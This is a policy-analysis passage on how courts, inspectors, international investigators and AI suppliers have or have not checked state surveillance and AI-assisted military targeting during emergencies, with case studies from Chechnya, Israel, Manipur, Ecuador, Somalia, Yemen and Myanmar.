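A hearing may be the first time anyone has to explain why software flagged a person. If the people the authorities in Xinjiang sent to camps had gone before independent judges, an official would have had to say what each of them had done. In the case of the woman whose sister called from abroad, the official would have had no act of hers to cite.

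A hearing protects a detainee much less if the judge accepts the score as evidence. In several Turkish cases, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an emergency did not excuse detention without facts to support the suspicion. It is unsettled whether a high score counts as such a fact. A score alone should not count when most people with that score are innocent, and a judge can find that out only by asking for the error rate.

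### Which governments have accepted these rules

India joined the Covenant in 1979 and Israel ratified it in 1991, according to the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Myanmar has neither signed nor ratified it. The Covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macao, which Britain and Portugal once governed, so China has obligations there that it does not have in Xinjiang.

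China and Myanmar therefore never have to justify an emergency under Article 4 or notify anyone of it. But the Committee considers that every state, whatever it has signed, must obey some rules, including the bans on hostage-taking, collective punishment, secret detention and arbitrary imprisonment. The law of war also binds Myanmar. No body, however, can regularly demand an explanation from either country under the Covenant.

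Israel accepts the Covenant but told the Committee in 2022 that the treaty did not apply outside national territory, and so not in the West Bank (UN Geneva, 2022). It said the same of Gaza, which it claimed not to have effectively controlled since 2005. The International Court of Justice had rejected the territorial argument in 2004. If Israel were right, it would owe no Covenant duties to the people its army scores in Gaza or photographs in Hebron.

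European governments have sent troops on many missions abroad, but as of 2023 none had derogated from the European Convention to cover one. The European judges read this, at least for wars between states, as a sign that governments think the Convention does not extend to such missions.

### Emergencies that do not end

The Committee regards derogation as exceptional and temporary. The European Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years.

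Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. When it ratified the Covenant, it declared a derogation from the article on liberty, limited to emergency measures that conflicted with that article. The notice did not mention privacy, so it does not exempt mass surveillance from the Covenant's privacy protections. The Committee has asked Israel to examine whether it still needs the emergency. Adalah (2022), a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, complained that parliament kept renewing it without any meaningful assessment. In July 2026 parliament also extended until January 2027 its wartime rules on detaining people it classes as terrorists, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года* (2026). Unlike a permanent law, rules with a short deadline at least require a new vote to stay in force.

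India has taken a different course with the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act of 1958. Once the authorities declare an area "disturbed", soldiers there may arrest people and search homes without a warrant. After a warning, they may shoot to kill people who defy a ban on carrying weapons or on gathering in groups of five or more. The Act has applied in parts of north-eastern India for decades, and a similar law has applied in Kashmir since 1990. In 1997 the Human Rights Committee told India that it was in effect using emergency powers without following the Covenant's notice procedure.

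Section 6 of the Act matters most for accountability because it bars anyone from prosecuting or suing a soldier for anything done under the Act without the central government's permission. Supporters say that insurgents and their sympathisers would otherwise bring large numbers of false cases against soldiers. This fear is reasonable, since the soldiers have to go back on patrol among the people who accuse them. But the government that sent the soldiers is a poor judge of whether a case is false. A court could dismiss malicious complaints just as well, and would have to give reasons.

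The rule can stop a prosecution after a misidentification, as it did in Nagaland. In December 2021 soldiers there opened fire on a pickup truck taking coal miners home from work and killed six of them. India's home minister told parliament it was a case of mistaken identity. State police brought charges against 30 soldiers, but in 2023 the central government refused permission to prosecute, and the case stopped. The truck had much in common with Barakat's van near Barisha, but there is no sign that AI played any part in the Nagaland killings. If software had picked out the truck, Section 6 would also have kept the software's records out of a criminal trial.

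Myanmar declared an emergency and also changed its ordinary laws. Within two weeks of the 2021 coup, the military suspended parts of a 2017 privacy law that had required officials to have legal authority to enter homes or intercept messages, and a court's permission to hold anyone for more than 24 hours. It also amended the Electronic Transactions Law that year. According to Human Rights Myanmar, the amendments let officials intercept personal data and access people's accounts without a warrant.

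A cybersecurity law followed in 2025. Human Rights Myanmar reports that it requires internet providers and social media companies to keep users' names, IP addresses, browsing logs and physical locations for at least three years, and that officials can demand the data without going to court. The regime ended its formal state of emergency in July 2025, but the law remained.

Keeping everyone's data for three years could let officials apply pattern-of-life analysis to the past. American special forces watching a house knew only what happened after they began. An official in Myanmar who becomes interested in a student today can in principle look up where she was two years ago, before anyone suspected her. The regime could also add data kept under the law to PSMS, its checkpoint database, though nobody has shown that it does. A state bound by Article 4 would struggle to defend the measure as strictly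 required, because it covers the whole country and has no end date.

### What AI laws leave out

AI legislation might have filled part of this gap, but the main laws exempt national security uses. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and testing for high-risk systems. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* explains that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The article, by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch, also criticises looser rules for police and border agencies.

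The EU exempted military AI from its AI rules because its treaties leave national security to the member states and its lawmakers thought the law of war was a better framework. But the law of war does not require armies to register a system, publish its error rate or let an outside auditor examine it. As a result, a European welfare office can face stricter rules on its fraud software than an army does on software that helps it decide whom to kill.

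The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act can apply when police use a military scoring tool for ordinary law enforcement, so much depends on whether a government calls an operation policing or national security. Governments fighting insurgents already have reasons to dispute such labels.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first binding treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join it. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still comply with human rights law, but states already had that obligation. Israel and the United States, the two governments with the best-documented targeting software, have both signed the convention, so the exemption covers them.

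Africa's rules on emergencies are, on paper, stricter than Europe's. According to the European Court's guide, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause, which would let states suspend rights in an emergency. The commission that interprets the Charter has taken this to mean that states may not suspend its rights even in a civil war. But the Charter does not expressly protect privacy, the first right that a surveillance system affects. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, mostly about economic development, and has no binding rules on AI in armed conflict. National data protection laws also have gaps. Just Security cites a study of 14 African countries in which security exemptions narrowed the law in seven.

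In a 2025 position paper, Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wrote that earlier counter-terrorism technologies had led to abuses against journalists, campaigners and political opponents, and that "there is good reason to expect the same from AI". He faulted the UN Security Council for paying too little attention to the risks when it urged states, including those with no independent courts, to adopt new technology. He saw promise in the EU's approach, provided that the exceptions for security, policing and borders did not become excessive.

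His prediction rests on experience with other tools, not on a count of harm done by AI, but the mechanism has been seen in Myanmar, where the regime classes its opponents as terrorists. A UN programme that supplies governments with software for screening air passengers is a small example of what he criticises in the Security Council. The programme has no human rights monitoring of its own and leaves complaints to national authorities. The software has no AI features yet, but the UN has said the next version may.

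### Where talks on military AI stand

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

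The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Russia blocked a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five others to open negotiations, as Stanciuc reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

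*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni. He expected the work to settle which weapons states should ban and which they should only regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

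Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the systems described so far. An officer approves each Lavender target, however briefly, and soldiers decided to fire on the van near Barisha, so neither case involves an autonomous weapon in this sense. The weapons convention also does not cover riots and other unrest below the level of armed conflict, such as the situation in Xinjiang.

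Separate UN discussions deal with military AI more broadly, including software that recommends targets. States met informally in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution, but only to exchange views, not to negotiate. States have also adopted several political declarations on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch objects that the vague language of "responsibility" can obscure duties that armies already have. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have rules on data, testing and human control. No major military power has agreed to that, and the weapons talks are unlikely to produce such an agreement because they require consensus.

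### What secrecy and speed really rule out

Governments have serious reasons for the exemptions. If insurgents learned which habits raise their score, they would change those habits. A file may identify an informer who would die if his name became public, or contain intelligence that an ally shared on condition of secrecy. Insurgents also move quickly, and a warrant that takes two days comes too late to stop a bomb that will go off tonight. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype that the British army tested in Estonia in 2025. The army said it cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. An army that refuses such tools may lose soldiers to an enemy that uses them.

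These arguments support some exemptions much better than others.

| Safeguard | Would it give away secrets? | Would it slow an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the software before use | No, if the army keeps the details | No |
| Saving each score, cutoff and model version | No, if the army protects the log | No |
| Publishing what raises a score | Yes | No |
| Publishing the share of flagged people who were fighters | Very little | No |
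| Telling people that they are on a list | Yes, during an investigation | No |
| A judge's approval before a search of records | No, if the hearing is closed | Sometimes |
| Bringing a prisoner before a judge | Partly | No |
| An independent decision on prosecuting soldiers | No, if the decision-maker has clearance | No |

The need for speed makes very few safeguards impractical, because most apply before or after the urgent part of an operation. An army can test its model months in advance, and a judge can review a prisoner's file while he is in custody. When a search of phone records can't wait, the law can let officials go ahead and seek approval within 48 hours, deleting the data if the judge refuses.

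Speed is a good reason to strike without outside approval when the target is about to attack, but a weak one when the army can choose when to strike. Israeli officers reportedly used a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" to wait until men came home, and an army that can wait like this has time to check who its target is.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a prisoner can't correct a file that only the judge sees. Palestinians who petition against security bans face the same difficulty. Officials can reduce the problem by giving the prisoner the parts of the allegation he could answer, such as dates and places, without saying how they got them. This won't always work, because in a small village a date alone may identify the informer. The government then has to choose between protecting its source and holding the prisoner. If it may do both whenever it likes, the court hearing that the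 Committee fought to preserve will catch few mistakes.

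## Which oversight has worked during conflicts and emergencies?

Outside bodies have often established what happened to civilians, and some have won compensation for families, but few have changed how a government fights in ways that lasted more than a few years. They can be judged by whether they could get the records, whether soldiers or police behaved differently afterwards, and whether the oversight outlasted both the emergency and the government that first tolerated it. Nearly all the experience with such oversight comes from operations without targeting software, because no court has yet publicly examined a strike in which AI helped to choose the target.

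### The European Court and Chechnya

In early February 2000, Chechen insurgents retreating from Grozny entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian forces bombed and shelled it. Zara Isayeva was fleeing with her family when a bomb killed her son and three nieces. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life and failed to investigate the attack effectively. Russia had not declared an emergency in Chechnya or suspended any rights, so the judges applied peacetime standards, which did not allow an army to drop heavy unguided bombs on an inhabited village.

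Russian investigators had collected operational orders, unit logbooks and casualty records, but the government withheld most of them from the court, according to the judgment (available on BAILII). The government also did not name the six legal acts that a panel of military experts had relied on when they cleared the commanders.

The evidence Russia did disclose was damaging. Two pilots described an attack with FAB-250 bombs, and an air base reported that fragments from one could fly 1,170 metres. A logbook showed that at 12.15 pm on 4 February a colonel had reported people with a white flag in his sector. When an investigator read him the entry, the colonel said that head injuries had impaired his memory. The investigator could ask about the flag only because a duty officer had written the report down at the time. This is a good reason to save a targeting system's scores and cutoffs automatically,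 before anyone has a motive to conceal them.

The military experts argued that giving civilians more time to leave would also have given the insurgents time to prepare, and might have led to more soldiers' deaths. The court accepted that the insurgents were dangerous, but it faulted the commanders for doing nothing beforehand to protect the villagers even though they expected the insurgents to come through the area.

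Activists from the human rights group Memorial complained that Russia paid compensation but those responsible went unpunished, according to Caucasian Knot's *HRC "Memorial" states authorities' unwillingness to execute ECtHR's decisions on Chechen cases* (2016). A committee of European governments supervises whether states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe's *Khashiyev and Akayeva group v. Russian Federation* (2024) shows that this committee had discussed the Chechen cases, which concern about 150 civilian deaths and almost 700 disappearances, at 45 meetings. Two of the missing people had turned up, and Russia had supplied enough information about its investigations to close only four cases. The court ruled on the Katyr-Yurt bombing twice more, in 2010 and 2015, because Russia had still not investigated it properly. Disappearances also continued,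 and a 2023 judgment concerned five people who vanished in Chechnya between 2016 and 2020.

Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The Council of Europe has reminded it that the earlier judgments still bind it, but Russia has sent the committee no information since June 2022. The families have an authoritative account of what the army did, which a future prosecutor could use. But the first judgment came five years after the bombing, and the court could order a government to pay compensation but could not make it prosecute anyone.

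### Israel's High Court and targeted killing

Israel's Supreme Court ruled on targeted killing in December 2006, almost five years after a human rights group, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, petitioned it. The judges allowed the practice only under certain conditions. They said the army must have well-founded information about who the target is and what he has done, must arrest him instead if it can do so without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders, and must weigh the expected harm to civilians. After an attack, independent investigators must examine whether the army identified the right person and whether the attack was justified.

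The ruling had some effect, in that the government agreed to an independent commission on a 2002 strike in Gaza. An Israeli aircraft had dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him, an aide and 13 civilians. A retired Supreme Court judge, Tova Strasberg-Cohen, came to chair the commission, which concluded in 2011 that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate in hindsight. It blamed faulty intelligence about who was in and around the house, and recommended no action against any individual.

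The court had set conditions for strikes but had no inspectors to check whether planners met them. Evidence about whether soldiers followed the rule on arrests came from a leak. In 2008 the newspaper Haaretz, using classified army documents, reported that commanders had approved operations to kill wanted men in the West Bank even where planners thought arrest was possible. The attorney general found nothing unlawful. Anat Kamm, the former soldier who had copied the documents, went to prison.

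The 2006 conditions are still law in Israel, and they apply well to AI targeting. A Lavender score might be part of the well-founded information they require, but a 20-second check that the target is male could not supply the rest. If the intelligence officers' testimony is accurate, the army stopped meeting a standard that the country's highest court had set. Only an investigation with access to the approval logs could establish whether it did, and the court left such investigations to the state.

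### India's Supreme Court and the killings in Manipur

Manipur is a state in north-eastern India where soldiers have fought insurgents for decades under the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act. In 2012 an association of victims' families asked the Supreme Court to order an investigation of 1,528 killings by soldiers and police since 1979. The authorities usually described the dead as militants who had died in gun battles.

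Rather than rely on the army's files, the court appointed a commission under a retired judge, Santosh Hegde, to examine six of the cases as a test. The commission concluded that none had been a genuine gun battle. Lawyers then gathered what information they could on all 1,528 deaths, but found enough to go on for only 655. Six cases are a small sample, and the families may have put forward their strongest ones, so the commission's finding does not show that all 1,528 were murders. But it was more than enough to justify examining the others.

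In July 2016 India's Supreme Court held that the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act gives soldiers no immunity from investigation, and that every credible allegation of excessive force needs a thorough inquiry, even in an area the government has declared "disturbed". It also rejected the idea that anyone carrying a weapon there in defiance of a ban is automatically an enemy. The same reasoning would apply to software that flags people from a few suspicious signs.

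In 2017 the court ordered India's federal Central Bureau of Investigation to investigate, starting with fewer than 100 cases that earlier inquiries had covered. The bureau moved slowly, and in 2018 the judges summoned its director to explain the delay. More than 350 soldiers asked the court that year to protect them from prosecution for actions on duty, and it dismissed their petition. Madan Lokur, the judge who had led the case, retired in December 2018, and the hearings largely stopped.

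Prosecuting soldiers also still required the central government's permission. In September 2024 the Supreme Court closed the criminal proceedings against the 30 soldiers accused over the killing of coal miners in Nagaland because the government had refused permission. The court had full power to investigate, but it could not get the soldiers tried without that permission.

It is hard to say whether the Manipur case saved lives. Killings by the security forces became much rarer in the years after the families' 2012 petition, and activists credit the court's attention. But deaths in the insurgency had already fallen steeply by 2010, so the court's scrutiny did not start the decline, though it may have kept deaths low.

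### Ecuador's disputed war

In January 2024 gunmen took over a television studio in Ecuador during a live broadcast. President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" the same day, named 22 gangs as terrorist organisations and ordered the armed forces to neutralise them under the law of war. If the situation was in fact an armed conflict, soldiers could lawfully attack gang fighters for being members.

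Ecuador's Constitutional Court had an advantage over the other courts because nobody has to sue for it to review an emergency decree. The president must send it every decree, and the constitution limits each one to 60 days, with one extension of 30. In May and June 2024 the judges struck down two of Noboa's decrees because the government had not produced sufficient evidence that the gangs were organised enough, and the violence intense enough, to count as an armed conflict. They said the existence of an armed conflict depends on the facts and that a president cannot create one by decree.

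They did not need a secret file to reach that conclusion. The court made the government prove its claim, so missing records hurt the government's case, whereas Isayeva and the families in Manipur had to overcome missing records themselves. Other courts could do the same with targeting software by giving its scores no weight until the army shows the software's error rate.

Noboa issued new decrees and kept soldiers on the streets. Later in 2024 the court accepted an emergency based on serious internal unrest but still rejected the claim of armed conflict. The soldiers therefore kept much of their practical power, although the court had denied them the legal authority to kill people for belonging to a group. In December 2024 an air force patrol in Guayaquil detained four boys aged between 11 and 15, who were later found dead. A year later an ordinary court gave members of the patrol long prison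 sentences.

In August 2025 the court also provisionally suspended parts of three new security laws, one of which let intelligence agencies collect data without a judge's order. Noboa then led a march against the judges through Quito, with posters showing their faces. The judges continued to rule against the government, but a president who campaigns against the court can make obeying its rulings look weak.

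### Two deaths or 71 in Somalia

Armies also review themselves. In March 2019 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said that its more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International, which had interviewed witnesses and studied satellite images and photographs, said that five of the strikes had killed 14 civilians.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports the command's objections to the outside count. AFRICOM said it had drone video and intercepted communications that Amnesty lacked. It also said that the insurgent group al-Shabaab had passed off old or doctored footage as evidence of civilian deaths and forced local people to make false claims, and that sending investigators into the group's territory would put more lives at risk. General Stephen Townsend, who later ran AFRICOM, complained in 2017, while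 leading the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, that Airwars' claims were often unsupported and helped the enemy.

Insurgents do lie about casualties, and witnesses living under their control may not be free to speak. Airwars deals with part of the problem by grading its sources. By February 2020 it had found 61 incidents in Somalia in which US action allegedly harmed civilians. It counted deaths only in the 31 that AFRICOM had confirmed or that at least two credible sources supported, where American forces had probably or certainly been active nearby. It put the dead in those incidents at between 71 and 139, compared with AFRICOM's figure of two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

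US Africa Command (AFRICOM) assessed 37 reports of civilian harm in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any witnesses, according to researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School. The danger of visiting the sites does not explain this. The same researchers reviewed 228 official US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and found that investigators had visited the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%, so some had interviewed witnesses without visiting the site.

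Without witnesses, AFRICOM was checking its strikes mostly against the same kind of evidence that had led to them. If drone video had made a farmer look like a fighter before a strike, it would probably do so afterwards too. An army that reviews its software's targets using the software's own data would have the same problem.

The two civilian deaths that AFRICOM did accept show how the process could fail. On 1 April 2018 it announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, soon after Amnesty's report, it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child.

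Outside pressure then changed how the command reported harm. From April 2020 it published regular assessments of allegations. Relatives and local media said that a strike near Jilib that February had killed 17-year-old Nurto Kusow and injured other members of her family. The command at first denied harming any civilians, but in July it accepted that the strike had killed one civilian and injured three. Publication depended on the command's willingness, however, and in 2025 it stopped sharing the assessments.

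### An office the Pentagon could not close

The United States went further than most countries in making civilian protection part of the military's work. According to Just Security, the Pentagon issued an action plan in 2022 after press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and demands from campaigners. The plan contained 133 tasks. Congress separately required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to train commanders, collect data on harm and study how to prevent it.

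The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found real progress by February 2025. The military had rewritten doctrine, including its main publication on targeting, and had revived a school for "red teams", whose members challenge a plan from the outside to catch errors such as a mistaken identification. A standard database of civilian harm was due to go into use that October. But the watchdog also found that the committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each task until December 2024, more than two years into a four-year plan. Slow hiring also delayed the work, and the plan was behind schedule even under the administration that wrote it.

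Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 and wanted to end the civilian-protection programme, which he considered "woke". ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he asked commanders to choose between cutting staff by 65%, keeping a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65% cut, and two asked to keep the full programme instead. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Only the Army's civilian leadership supported closing the programme, arguing that it duplicated other work.

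That last argument has some basis, since American commands already had lawyers and targeting staff whose job includes avoiding civilian harm. But those people were also in place during the botched strikes that led to the plan, and the commanders, who would have gained from losing the office if it were redundant, asked to keep it.

Hegseth went ahead with the cuts, and staff learned in March 2025 that their offices would close, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. The number of people working on civilian protection across the department fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen, and at Central Command it fell from 16 to one. The Army stopped paying for the database. Senators protested in an April 2026 letter, published by Senator Luján's office (2026), that the cuts at the regional commands exceeded 90%.

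The Center survived because a law requires it. The Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement in May 2025, but it was still in force a year later. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Center shrank from 40 people to nine, and officials kept those nine away from major investigations, including the one into the school strike in Minab. Wes Bryant, its former chief of harm assessments, said the department kept a small part of the programme so that it could claim to be following the law. Bryant is not neutral, because he lost his job there, but a serving official agreed with him.

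The remaining staff built an AI assistant that analyses data on where civilians live and work. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97%. If the assessments are as good as before, nine people could help far more units, but the Center has published no comparison of their accuracy. The Army had also dropped the database that would have shown, over time, whether civilians had been in places the assistant considered safe to strike.

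Congress requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report civilian casualties. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence to Southern Command and learned that the command had no procedure for receiving it. The Pentagon redirected Airwars to the Center.

The inspector general recommended that the department write a plan for complying with the law. The under secretary for policy partly agreed but rejected the need for such a plan, so the recommendation remained unresolved. An inspector general can generally see classified files, which few outsiders can, but cannot give commanders orders, and the public may not see the results. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General completed an evaluation of how the agency that runs much of Maven had integrated it, but the whole report is classified, with no redacted version. In May the office announced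 a review of targeting at Southern Command, which carries out the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (DoD Inspector General).

The commanders may still partly prevail. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, or 35% of the original number, which would amount to the 65% cut that nine commands had chosen more than a year earlier. The Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration at the end of August, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026). In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a multinational group on civilian protection that it had helped to found, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

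### What the Pentagon accepted in Yemen

Congress also requires an annual report on civilian casualties, and this duty proved harder to weaken. In the report for 2025, which became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that three strikes on Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. The strikes were part of a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. One strike killed 80 people, most of them port workers, at the port of Ras Isa, and another killed 68 in a detention centre. Airwars found only one comparable American admission, of 105 deaths in a single strike in 2017 (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

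According to the Associated Press (2026), the Pentagon accepted that a strike had caused harm if intelligence, imagery and public reporting showed this was "more likely than not". That is a sensible standard for counting harm, which does not require proving anyone guilty. It also allowed for outside evidence, and Airwars had referred all three strikes to the military.

The Airwars and Pentagon figures are close where they overlap. For the port, Airwars had found at least 84 deaths and the Pentagon accepted 80. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, Airwars had first found three or four and the Pentagon accepted five. This is good evidence against the charge that outside monitors routinely inflate their counts, though it covers only strikes that the Pentagon agreed had harmed civilians.

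The official count leaves out the smaller strikes. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, so about 70 deaths in some 27 incidents do not appear in the official count. Strikes that kill two or three people leave less footage and attract fewer reporters. They are also the kind that an army fighting insurgents carries out most often, and that a wrong name on a target list would produce. A review process that works for a strike that sets a port on fire may miss nearly all of these smaller ones.

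The official count also left out everyone killed on the boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). In *Total Whitewash*, Turse (2026) quotes government officials who called the report "sickening" and a "joke". If the Pentagon treats everyone on a boat as a combatant, better counting will not add those deaths to the civilian total. Someone outside the department would have to review how it classifies the dead.

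The system also weakened in the next war. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that he knew of one civilian casualty incident after more than 13,600 US strikes on Iran. Airwars had recorded more than 300 since the war began, though Israeli strikes may have caused some of them. When a senator asked about reports of damage to 22 schools, Cooper replied that there was "no way we can corroborate that", according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The abandoned database could have helped his staff check those reports.

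### Investigators who cannot enter Myanmar

An international body can collect evidence even when no domestic court or legislature will investigate. The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar in 2018 to collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes there. Myanmar has never let the investigators in, so they interview refugees and defectors abroad and study satellite images, photographs and online posts. Facebook also gave them millions of items from accounts it had removed, an unusual case of a company's records reaching war crimes investigators.

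The Mechanism's August 2026 report draws on evidence from more than 1,600 sources and witnesses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Investigators say Myanmar's military has escalated airstrikes against civilians*, the report describes motorised paraglider pilots who cut their engines near a target so that people below would not hear them. It also documents more "double-tap" attacks, in which a second strike hits people who have come to help the wounded. The investigators are examining armed groups opposed to the regime too, including allegations that members of the Arakan Army committed rape and summary executions. Investigating both sides makes it harder to dismiss them as advocates for the resistance.

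The Mechanism prepares case files for courts but cannot arrest or try anyone itself. It has shared material with the International Criminal Court, prosecutors in Argentina, and the parties to the genocide case at the International Court of Justice. In November 2024 the ICC's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, over crimes against the Rohingya. A court in Argentina issued its own warrant in February 2025. Evidence gathered from outside the country can restrict where a general travels and support a civil judgment against a state, but soldiers in Myanmar kept bombing civilians during the investigation.

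Investigators outside a country find it harder to document harm from software than from bombs. A survivor can describe a paraglider, and a crater shows up on a satellite image, but a person arrested by police at a checkpoint sees only a tablet. To show who put a name on the regime's watchlist, the Mechanism would need a copy of the database, an official who defects with documents, or records from a foreign supplier. One leaked program can reveal a lot, as the phone app from Xinjiang did.

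The Mechanism's best feature is that it does not need the regime's consent, so a change of policy in Naypyidaw cannot close it. But it depends on UN money, and the UN's budget crisis forced the Mechanism to plan staff cuts in 2025. This funding matters because evidence of a murder may have to be kept for decades before a court is ready to use it.

### Can suppliers be a check when armies can replace them?

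Companies sometimes know what an army is doing before a judge does, and they can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven. Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's withdrawal delayed the project, but other contractors took over the work, and Palantir's platform became the centre of Maven. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The employees had changed what one company did for about seven years, but they had not limited how the military could use the software.

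In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to help choose targets. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the Israeli army had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. A second review found evidence supporting parts of the reports, and in September the company cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services.

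That took about seven weeks, compared with five years for the High Court's ruling on targeted killing. But Microsoft said it had reviewed only its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using, and not the ministry's data. It could therefore confirm that the unit was using a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not whom the unit had recorded or whether a recording had led to a strike. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

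In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contrast, the customer punished the supplier. The Pentagon demanded the freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose, and it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic sued, and in the first rulings a judge in California blocked the blacklisting, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

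The Pentagon had a respectable argument. Voters choose the government but not a software company's executives, so it seems odd for a supplier to decide what soldiers may do. An executive could also refuse for bad reasons, or withdraw a tool that soldiers were relying on in the middle of an operation. The argument would be stronger if public law already limited military AI, but the main AI laws exempt national security, so "any lawful purpose" can exclude very little.

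Anthropic's two limits would not have protected most of the people in this account, including the men in the van near Barisha. The company did not object to surveillance of foreigners as such or to software that recommends a target to an officer.

A supplier's refusal has the most force when the supplier is hard to replace. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and the military had built Anthropic's into its main targeting platform, which is presumably why the president's order allowed six months to remove it. Companies can slow the spread of the newest tools, but they have little leverage over older ones. An army does not need the best language model to score phone records, a method the NSA tested in 2012 with standard techniques. A government can also download an open-weight model, which its maker cannot switch off.

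A supplier can also make matters worse by leaving. When Telenor sold its Myanmar business in 2022, control of the business and its customers' records passed to a group that included a local firm with ties to the military. A supplier that stays and refuses particular requests may protect people better than one that leaves, if its employees can refuse without being arrested.

Suppliers could play a more reliable role by preserving records. A government that buys targeting software could require the vendor to keep a sealed log of the records an investigator would need, and to open it to an inspector. The army could then replace the company without losing the evidence. No vendor has an incentive to offer such a log on its own, because the customer would prefer a competitor that keeps none, so a legislature would have to require one from every vendor.

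### The answers side by side

| Oversight | Could it get the records? | Did it change conduct? | Did it outlast the emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights on Chechnya | In part; Russia withheld most military documents | Russia paid compensation, but disappearances continued | The judgments still bind Russia, which stopped answering in 2022 |
| Israel's High Court on targeted killing | The state controlled them; a leak supplied the evidence on arrests | New legal conditions and one commission; doubtful compliance | Yes as law; testimony from Gaza suggests little effect in practice |
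| India's Supreme Court on Manipur | For 655 of 1,528 deaths | Investigations began; effect on killings unclear | Hearings largely stopped after 2018 |
| Ecuador's Constitutional Court | It made the government prove its case | It struck down decrees; soldiers stayed on the streets | Still ruling in 2025, under attack from the president |
| AFRICOM's own reviews | Yes, but it interviewed no witnesses | Regular public reports from 2020 | No; it stopped sharing assessments in 2025 |
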